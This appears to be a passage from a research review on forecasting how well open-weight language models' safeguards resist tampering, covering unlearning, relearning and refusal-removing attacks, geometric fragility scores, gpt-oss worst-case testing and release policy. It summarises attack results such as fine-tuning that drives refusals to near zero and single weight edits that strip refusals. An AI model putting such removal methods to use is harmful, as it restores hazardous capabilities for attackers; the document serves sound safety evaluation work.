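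The experiment used 65 models. Sixty-four were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct saved during the unlearning of hazardous biology, eight for each of eight unlearning methods, and the other was a released TAR model. Each model was tested with 11 attacks, five that changed only the prompt and six that changed the activations or weights, to measure how much each attack raised accuracy on the WMDP biology questions.

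The main aim was to predict how well attacks that use only prompts would work, including ones not yet invented. Perturbing the activations, deleting unimportant weights, and fine-tuning on harmless text all had results that correlated with those of the best prompt attack. Fine-tuning on biology papers was more useful as an upper limit, since in 64 of the 65 models the better of two such attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack.

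A harder test used an attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept from most of the team. The correlations were weaker, although weight deletion and harmless fine-tuning were still somewhat predictive. The upper limit held for 60 of the 65 models, but it can be very loose. For example, the best version unlearned with representation rerouting, the circuit-breaking method, scored 28% after the best prompt attack and 66% after the best tampering attack.

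Che and colleagues then fitted a regression to predict the result of the worst prompt attack, each time leaving out all the models made by one unlearning method. With four predictors, adding tampering results to the prompt results improved the fit from 0.77 to 0.83. A test of a geometric score could copy this design, because it simulates the position of an auditor who receives a model trained by an unknown method.

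The study also found that three combinations of the 11 attacks accounted for 89% of the variation in robustness across models, so an auditor might learn most of what the full set would show from a few well-chosen attacks. However, the analysis didn't put the attacks on a common scale, so those with the most variable results count most. The most important combination separated fine-tuning on biology papers from all the other attacks, which suggests that prompt attacks are a poor substitute for fine-tuning.

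For the best version from each of the paper's eight methods, accuracy after the best prompt attack has a rank correlation of −0.16 with accuracy after the best tampering attack. The correlation is even more negative, at −0.59, for accuracy before any attack, so the models that seemed to have forgotten the most tended to score highest after tampering. This comparison covers only eight methods, and all the models share one base model. In a second experiment, the team tested harmful requests on nine models fine-tuned from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found no clear correlation between the results of prompt attacks and tampering attacks.

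For unlearning, a very small attack can be almost as informative as a large one because it causes so much of the damage. A single update on harmless biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. A forecast adds little once a model has failed that test.

### When small attacks mislead

Hossain and colleagues' weakened LoRA attack raised the harmfulness score of undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 0.39 and that of Qwen3-8B to 0.56. An auditor would have concluded from these scores that the Llama model was clearly more resistant. Harmful LoRA fine-tuning at full strength raised the scores to 0.83 for Llama and 0.81 for Qwen. The weak attack measured a real difference in how much effort an attacker needs, but the difference disappeared as the attacker's budget grew.

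Defences can have the same effect. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) introduces a defence that slows harmful fine-tuning, but under the strongest attacks TAR and RepNoise reach similar harmfulness scores. A defence like TAR could also completely defeat a short attack that stops during the early instability Qi and colleagues found.

Results from a small attack may also be a poor guide to attacks of another type. *REBEL* (2026) compares two unlearning methods that had similar forgetting scores and similar recovery during 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous biology. An automated search for prompts that would extract the knowledge succeeded 60% of the time against the first method and 33% against the second. On invented biographies, the order was reversed, with 36% for the first and 60% for the second.

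### A rough direct comparison

No published study appears to have tested a geometric score and a short attack as forecasts of the same larger attack. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues compare FRAG with a relearning attack only on the resources each requires. However, they attacked each unlearned model in three ways, so their published averages allow a rough comparison. The table shows how well different forecasts rank the five unlearning methods by recovery under the strongest attack, which used both the retained and the forgotten biographies. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking.

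| Forecast | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength before any attack | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Weight distance | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| FRAG | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Attack with forgotten biographies only | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Attack with retained biographies only | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Strongest attack on the other model | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Both smaller attacks ranked the methods better than FRAG did. Looking up how each method had done on the other model gave the most consistent forecast. A developer could do this by attacking a small model before training a large one, but it wouldn't help with a new method.

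With only five methods, a random ranking reaches 0.6 or more about one time in six, so these differences are only suggestive. The comparison also favours the smaller attacks because they use some of the same data as the strongest attack.

### Costs, and where geometry could add something

Che and colleagues say their fine-tuning attacks use at most 16 updates and 128 examples, although an appendix lists some with up to 50 updates and 400 examples. At 512 tokens each, 128 examples come to about 66,000 tokens. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it, so an attack of that size takes about as much computation as reading 200,000 tokens. Computing the Geometric Fragility Score involves running 1,000 prompts through two models, which is 40,000 tokens if the average prompt has 20. The score therefore takes about a fifth as much computation as the attack, but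 both are small jobs.

Testing the tampered model usually takes more compute than tampering with it, because the model has to generate answers. Some geometric scores also require generated answers. VISAGE needs about 4,800, roughly nine times as many as Peng and colleagues used to test each fine-tuned model.

A full sweep takes far longer. TamperBench's search over eight fine-tuning attacks takes 320 runs per model. If each run took half an hour, as the shortest attack by Chen, Hsieh and colleagues did on their 1B model, the sweep would take 160 hours on one machine, so an auditor has good reason to want a forecast of its results. But a short attack can provide one in a small fraction of that time, so a geometric score has to add information that the short attack doesn't provide.

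Whether it does depends on how much the two overlap. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the correlations of the short attack and the geometric score with the sweep's result, and $r_{12}$ their correlation with each other. Together they explain this share of the variation:

$$R^2 = \frac{r_1^2 + r_2^2 - 2\,r_1 r_2 r_{12}}{1 - r_{12}^2}$$

Suppose the short attack correlates with the sweep at 0.8 and the geometric score at 0.6. The short attack alone explains 64% of the variation. Adding the score leaves that share at 64% if the two forecasts correlate with each other at 0.7, but raises it to 84% if they correlate at 0.2. A geometric score that predicts fairly well by itself could therefore be useless to an auditor who has already run a short attack, while one that measures something different could help a lot.

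Geometry seems most likely to add information when short attacks give misleading results. In a model like TAR, unusually large gradients could be a sign that a failed short attack proves little. A geometric score could also help a developer compare hundreds of versions of a model during training. For hazardous knowledge, computing a score is also safer than running a relearning attack, which creates a model with the dangerous ability restored if it succeeds.

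## Using a forecast in a release decision

A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can't withdraw them afterwards, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework is by Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. If researchers find a flaw after release, the developer can publish a corrected version, but users have to choose to install it, and an attacker will keep the old copy. The developer also can't see how people use or change the model. Before release, it therefore has to assess the worst version that someone could plausibly make from the published one.

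This asymmetry favours waiting when the evidence is unclear, since a developer that withholds a model can still release it later. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which sets out the release policy of the American AI company Thinking Machines, adds that a withheld model can become less risky to release as the world's defences improve.

Because a released model can't be recalled, a forecast also can't guarantee that its safeguards will withstand future attacks. Researchers can calibrate a forecast only on attacks that exist at the time, while copies of the model remain available to people who invent better ones. In Young's comparison, for example, Gemma-4-31B withstood direction-based edits fairly well but lost almost all its refusals to the optimisation-based edit. A developer who had tested only the direction-based edits before release could not have corrected the mistake afterwards.

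### What guidance and law ask for

Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by the capabilities that a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning, rather than by its behaviour as released. A capability that would be tolerable in a hosted model can therefore be too dangerous to publish. They consider it necessary to test capabilities under adversarial fine-tuning, and they want developers to consider pruning, model merging, compression and several other changes too. They also want auditors to have full access to the weights and internal states. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, also favours full-access audits, because testing inputs and outputs doesn't reveal the risks of modification. Auditors with this access could compute any of the scores described so far, but Tse and colleagues ask them to simulate attacks.

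Casper and colleagues also consider tampering tests necessary. They warn that without common tests, developers have an incentive to game evaluations with superficial safeguards.

The framework sorts models into three zones. A developer may publish a green model in full, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one. A model is green only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original and its likely modifications, including uncensored versions. Taken literally, this means a forecast that refusals will be hard to remove would do little to make a model green, unless the forecast is reliable enough to rule out an uncensored version. The durability of refusals could matter more in the yellow zone, where the risk is tolerable only with mitigations, because safety training is the only mitigation that still applies once the weights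 are public. Tse and colleagues say estimates of remaining risk should carry wider uncertainty for open-weight models than for hosted ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a similar tiered approach, in which access depends on demonstrated safety and the context of the release.

Any statement about the worst plausible version of a model depends on who is attacking it. Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers usually leave the attacker unstated or describe it inconsistently. The taxonomy describes an attacker by technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the dangerous field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang wants developers to fix this profile before they run any tests, much as medical researchers register the analysis of a trial in advance. A forecast should also specify the attacker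 in advance, for example "resistant to an amateur with a day and one graphics processor", so that others can check the claim.

The law is less specific about method. According to Tse and colleagues, the code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls for providers of open models with systemic risk to evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. "Adversarial tests" could mean attacks on the weights or only attacks through prompts, so it is unclear from this summary how much tampering a provider must simulate. Under the code, someone who significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk becomes its provider, with a provider's duties. This rule may influence companies, but it is unlikely to deter an anonymous attacker.

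Zhang reports that California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to disclose how they govern and reduce risk. Zhang also cites government documents, including a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, that recognise restricting open-weight releases as one of the strongest safeguards available. But no government has a clear mechanism for deciding when to restrict them. For biological, chemical and cyber misuse, governments have so far mostly required transparency and rarely prescribed technical measures.

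### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI set the precedent for tampering tests in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed that a determined attacker would remove the model's refusals, and measured what the model could do afterward. Their hypothetical attacker had strong technical skills and could collect specialised data and spend at least a million dollars on computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. Developers of other recent open-weight models had estimated harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests.

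The team first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

In biology, tests of the released model alone would have been misleading. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version exceeded the estimated score of human experts. Overall, the fine-tuned model did slightly worse than OpenAI's o3, beating it by one point on one test and trailing on the others. OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

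In cybersecurity, removing refusals made no difference, because the original model had never refused the test tasks. Specialised training raised its score on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error. Every model failed the simulated attacks on computer networks unless it received hints.

A perfect forecast of how easily gpt-oss would lose its refusals would therefore have added little, because it would have been irrelevant to the cyber results and in biology would only have confirmed what the team had already assumed.

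OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the two questions behind the company's assessment. The first was whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity. An internal safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that attackers could not. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. OpenAI concluded that it would not, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned version. Wallace and colleagues say these results contributed to the decision to release.

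Whether fine-tuned gpt-oss outperformed other open models depended on when the comparison was made. SecureBio, a non-profit that OpenAI engaged as an outside assessor, found that it generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open model then available for comparison. Two newer open models released during OpenAI's review were competitive with fine-tuned gpt-oss. A developer that compares its model only with what is already available can always cite the latest release to justify its own. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn that a series of releases could gradually reach dangerous levels of capability without any single release being a clear step up.

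OpenAI made the comparison strict in one respect by fine-tuning only gpt-oss and testing its competitors as released. But OpenAI may have underestimated the worst case, because its training sets were fairly small, its software tools were simple, and it didn't try to restore the biology text it had filtered out before training. Outside experts made 22 recommendations about the method. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the experts had marked as highly urgent.

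### What developers published in 2026

In July 2026, Thinking Machines reported that it had run a test like OpenAI's on Inkling, its 975-billion-parameter model. The company fine-tuned versions of Inkling and a smaller sibling to comply with harmful requests, then tested their abilities in cybersecurity and in fields relevant to weapons of mass destruction. It concluded that these versions offered no help beyond what existing open models provide. Neither its policy statement nor its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives their scores, so outsiders can't tell how close the comparison was.

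In its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its assessment of a 32-billion-parameter coding model because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. OpenAI assumed a very different attacker, and Zhang's taxonomy would at least make that difference visible. Meta's assumption would be reasonable if every attacker had to tamper with the model alone, but Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download and run.

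Meta's own tests did not include malicious fine-tuning. Some answers to hacking challenges gave only a general description of the steps, possibly because of safety training, so the scores may understate what the model could do with its safeguards removed. Meta acknowledges this and plans to add malicious fine-tuning to future assessments.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Z.ai postponed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, a skill Z.ai had specifically trained. Selected security partners got access first. In eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, a researcher at Concordia AI says that, to the best of their knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. *GLM-5.3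 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting one at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, present this release as an example of good staging. They say that Z.ai published the weights after completing its safety evaluations, but they don't say whether those evaluations included tampering. In tests by Huang and colleagues, a single edit removed most of the refusals of a related model, GLM-5.3-Flash.

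None of these developers appears to have used measurements of activations or weights to predict how well its safeguards would resist tampering. OpenAI and Thinking Machines did not need such a forecast, because they assumed the safeguards would fail.

### Screening when most models are breakable

A forecast that seems accurate can be a poor basis for approving a release. Suppose attackers can break the safeguards of 95 out of 100 models, and a test correctly flags 90% of the breakable models but wrongly flags 20% of the resistant ones. On average, about 70% of the models it doesn't flag would still be breakable. The test's rates are hypothetical, and probably better than current scores achieve.

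Of the 95 breakable models, the test flags 85.5 on average and passes 9.5. Of the five resistant models, it flags one and passes four. So 13.5 models pass, and 9.5 of them, or about 70%, are breakable. In general, if a share $b$ of models is breakable, and the test flags a share $s$ of the breakable models and a share $f$ of the resistant ones, then

$$P(\text{breakable} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{b(1-s)}{b(1-s) + (1-b)(1-f)}$$

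The same test would be much more informative if fewer models were breakable:

| Breakable models out of 100 | Breakable among those that pass | Breakable among those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 70% | 99% |
| 80 | 33% | 95% |
| 50 | 11% | 82% |
| 20 | 3% | 53% |

In the first row, a flag raises the auditor's probability that the model is breakable only from 95% to 99%. To reduce the share of breakable models among those that pass to 10%, the test would have to flag 99.5% of the breakable ones.

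All 21 models that Hossain and colleagues tested for TamperBench failed under at least one attack, so assuming that 95 models in 100 are breakable is not pessimistic. If 5% of all models were resistant, a random sample of 21 would still contain no resistant models about one time in three. The result is therefore compatible with 95 breakable models in 100, and also with 100.

An auditor can lower the share of models that count as breakable by asking a narrower question, such as whether safeguards survive a weak attack with a fixed budget. This makes the forecast more informative, but a pass only means that the model probably withstands that attack.

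Whether a forecast should influence release also depends on the benefit and harm that release could bring. Suppose releasing a model brings a benefit $B$ and, if its safeguards are breakable, a harm $H$. Release is worthwhile if the probability that they are breakable is below $B/H$. This probability is 0.95 without the test, 0.70 after a pass, and 0.99 after a flag. The test can therefore change the decision only if $B/H$ lies between 0.70 and 0.99, or equivalently if the harm is between about 1.01 and 1.4 times the benefit. The developer should withhold the model even after a pass if the harm is ten times the benefit, and release it even after a flag if the harm is smaller than the benefit. This calculation treats safeguards as either breakable or not, and ignores how much effort breaking them takes. Still, it suggests that for the most dangerous models, where developers would most like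 to have a forecast, one of this quality would rarely change the decision.

### Comparing checkpoints

A forecast that is too weak to decide a release can still be useful for smaller decisions, such as choosing among checkpoints, the versions of a model that developers save during training. Checkpoints usually share an architecture, a size and a prompt format, so their scores are easier to compare than scores from different models.

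Even a weakly predictive score could help a developer choose which checkpoint to release. Suppose scores and tamper resistance are both normally distributed across 100 independent checkpoints, with a correlation of 0.3. The highest-scoring checkpoint will on average score 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Its expected resistance is therefore 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 standard deviations above the mean, compared with zero for a checkpoint picked at random. The gain would be smaller in practice because neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other. The developer can also guard against a wrong forecast by attacking the few highest-scoring checkpoints before choosing one.

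In the same example, the checkpoint selected for its score looks 2.5 standard deviations better than average but is only 0.75 better, so the developer shouldn't report that score as evidence of resistance. If the developer also keeps using the score to choose training methods, the models' scores may improve faster than their resistance, as with the hardened models discussed earlier.

Researchers haven't shown that any score achieves even this modest correlation across checkpoints. The 64 checkpoints that Che and colleagues saved during unlearning would be good for testing this, because the team has already attacked all of them.

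Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the relevant tests whenever the training data, the post-training method or the architecture changes materially. A sudden change in a score between two versions could also prompt a new round of attacks, even when nobody expected the update to affect safety. Scheduled tests should go ahead even if the score has not changed.

### Deciding which attacks to run

Casper and colleagues say that testing attacks exhaustively would take too much computing, and that nobody yet knows which configurations are essential and which are redundant. A forecast could help auditors decide where to start. If refusal separates cleanly from ordinary answers, as in the one model that the Cleave diagnostic correctly flagged, an auditor might search more thoroughly for weight edits. Unusually large gradients, like those in TAR models, would be a reason to try attacks that avoid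 early instability.

In the screening example, someone looking for resistant models could attack only the 13 or 14 that pass, instead of all 100, and find four of the five resistant ones with about an eighth of the work. A research group looking for promising defences would probably accept missing the fifth. The saving matters less to a developer with one model to release.

A forecast could steer auditors away from the attack that works. A sensible compromise is to run a fixed set of different attacks on every model and use the forecast only to guide the remaining effort. Auditors should also spend some of that effort on attacks that are predicted to be unlikely to work, so they can find out when the forecast is wrong.

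The alternative to using a forecast this way is to run short attacks, which already take little computing time and show directly how a model responds. But the low risk is a reason to try a forecast here, because a wrong one wastes some computing time and the auditor still bases any conclusions on the attack results.

Casper and colleagues also raise the problem of evaluating thousands of published models on platforms such as Hugging Face, where fine-tuning each one would take a lot of compute. A platform could use a score that is quick to compute to pick models for closer study. It wouldn't need the score to find models whose safeguards are already gone, since sending them a few harmful requests would reveal that.

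### Warning people who fine-tune in good faith

People who fine-tune a model for ordinary purposes aren't trying to defeat its safeguards, so a forecast meant for them doesn't have to withstand an adaptive attacker. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) advises organisations choosing a model to fine-tune to check whether its developer prioritises safety or capability. A measured fragility score could be more informative than the developer's stated priorities if it predicts how much fine-tuning on common tasks damages the safeguards.

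These users could also benefit from measurements taken during fine-tuning, which come too late for a forecast before release. Retention, the share of the separation between harmful and harmless requests that survives fine-tuning, fell early in runs that later weakened refusals. A developer could publish the probes and prompts needed to measure retention along with the weights, so that users can check their own runs. This would help attackers little, since they can compute a refusal direction themselves in minutes.

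The main objection to labelling a model with a single fragility score is that the damage from fine-tuning depends heavily on the task. The maths problems that did the most damage to one small model did the least to another, so a single label could falsely reassure some users. Users can also test the tuned model's refusals, which takes little effort and directly measures what they care about. Thinking Machines advises anyone who deploys Inkling to run their own safety evaluation and to filter inputs and outputs. A fragility score could help users decide how thorough to be, but even users of a model with a good score would still need the evaluation and the filters.

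A developer that releases a model in stages could gather better evidence before publishing the weights. Thinking Machines runs a service called Tinker, which lets customers fine-tune models while the weights stay on the company's servers. The company describes this as a stage between ordinary hosted access and open weights. It can monitor use and revoke access, though customers who can fine-tune a model can also misuse it more seriously than those who can only prompt it. The company could test whether the tuned models still refuse harmful requests, learn which ordinary fine-tuning tasks weaken the safeguards, and check a forecast against the results.

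### Should tamper resistance affect release at all?

Many people who think about open-weight releases would not use a forecast to approve one. They think a developer should assume that the safeguards will fail and ask only whether the model without them is too dangerous to release. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both worked this way. Thinking Machines writes that refusal "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard" in an open-weight model. This rule prevents a mistaken belief in some defence from leading to a dangerous release.

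The rule still depends on measuring dangerous capability well, which is becoming harder. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told a committee of Canada's parliament in February 2026 that current tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month, Anthropic acknowledged that it might soon struggle to rule out the next level of dangerous capability. Users may also find ways to draw more capability from a published model than its developer did, so the measured worst case can rise after release.

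A strict capability rule also does more harm as models improve, because it would eventually keep every strong model closed, including to defenders and safety researchers. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI gave tamper resistance no weight in 2025, but they expect that even small open models may one day reach the High threshold if progress continues at a similar pace. They say that continuing to release models safely would then require new approaches, and they mention a form of tamper resistance, methods that prevent users from fine-tuning a model for certain tasks.

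Others argue that safeguards are useful if they make attacks harder or more expensive, even if the safeguards eventually fail. Attackers differ in skill, money and patience, and some will give up. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning and running the largest open models requires substantial computing power and expertise, which already keeps many people out. The full version of Inkling, for example, needs at least two terabytes of GPU memory. If safeguards held for several weeks, defenders could also use the model to find and repair software flaws while attackers were still trying to remove the safeguards. Defenders would have many flaws to repair in that time, since Z.ai reported 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects when it announced GLM-5.3.

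These benefits shrink if one attacker's work can serve everyone else. Suppose 500 people have the skills to remove a model's safeguards, and the cost deters 99% of them. If each decides independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} = 0.993$$

If someone removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result, the difficulty of removing them no longer protects against anyone who can download the altered model. That difficulty protects better when attackers have reasons not to share, such as wanting to stay hidden or having used secret data. The safeguards also have to hold long enough to be useful, since ones that attackers can remove within minutes would add almost nothing to a two-week head start.

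The disagreement mostly concerns refusal, which hides capabilities that the model still has. If a developer has kept dangerous knowledge out of a model, as in *Deep Ignorance*, the worst plausible version depends on how much data and computing an attacker would need to put it back, so even someone who cares only about capability has to estimate those amounts. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology-related datasets used to train gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction. Wallace and colleagues didn't test whether restoring the missing text would make gpt-oss more dangerous, so OpenAI's test left this question partly open.

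A reliable forecast of relearning would be valuable here, but it would have to estimate the resources an attacker would need in absolute terms, such as tokens of specialised text. A ranking of models would not be enough, because the most resistant of ten models may still be easy to retrain.
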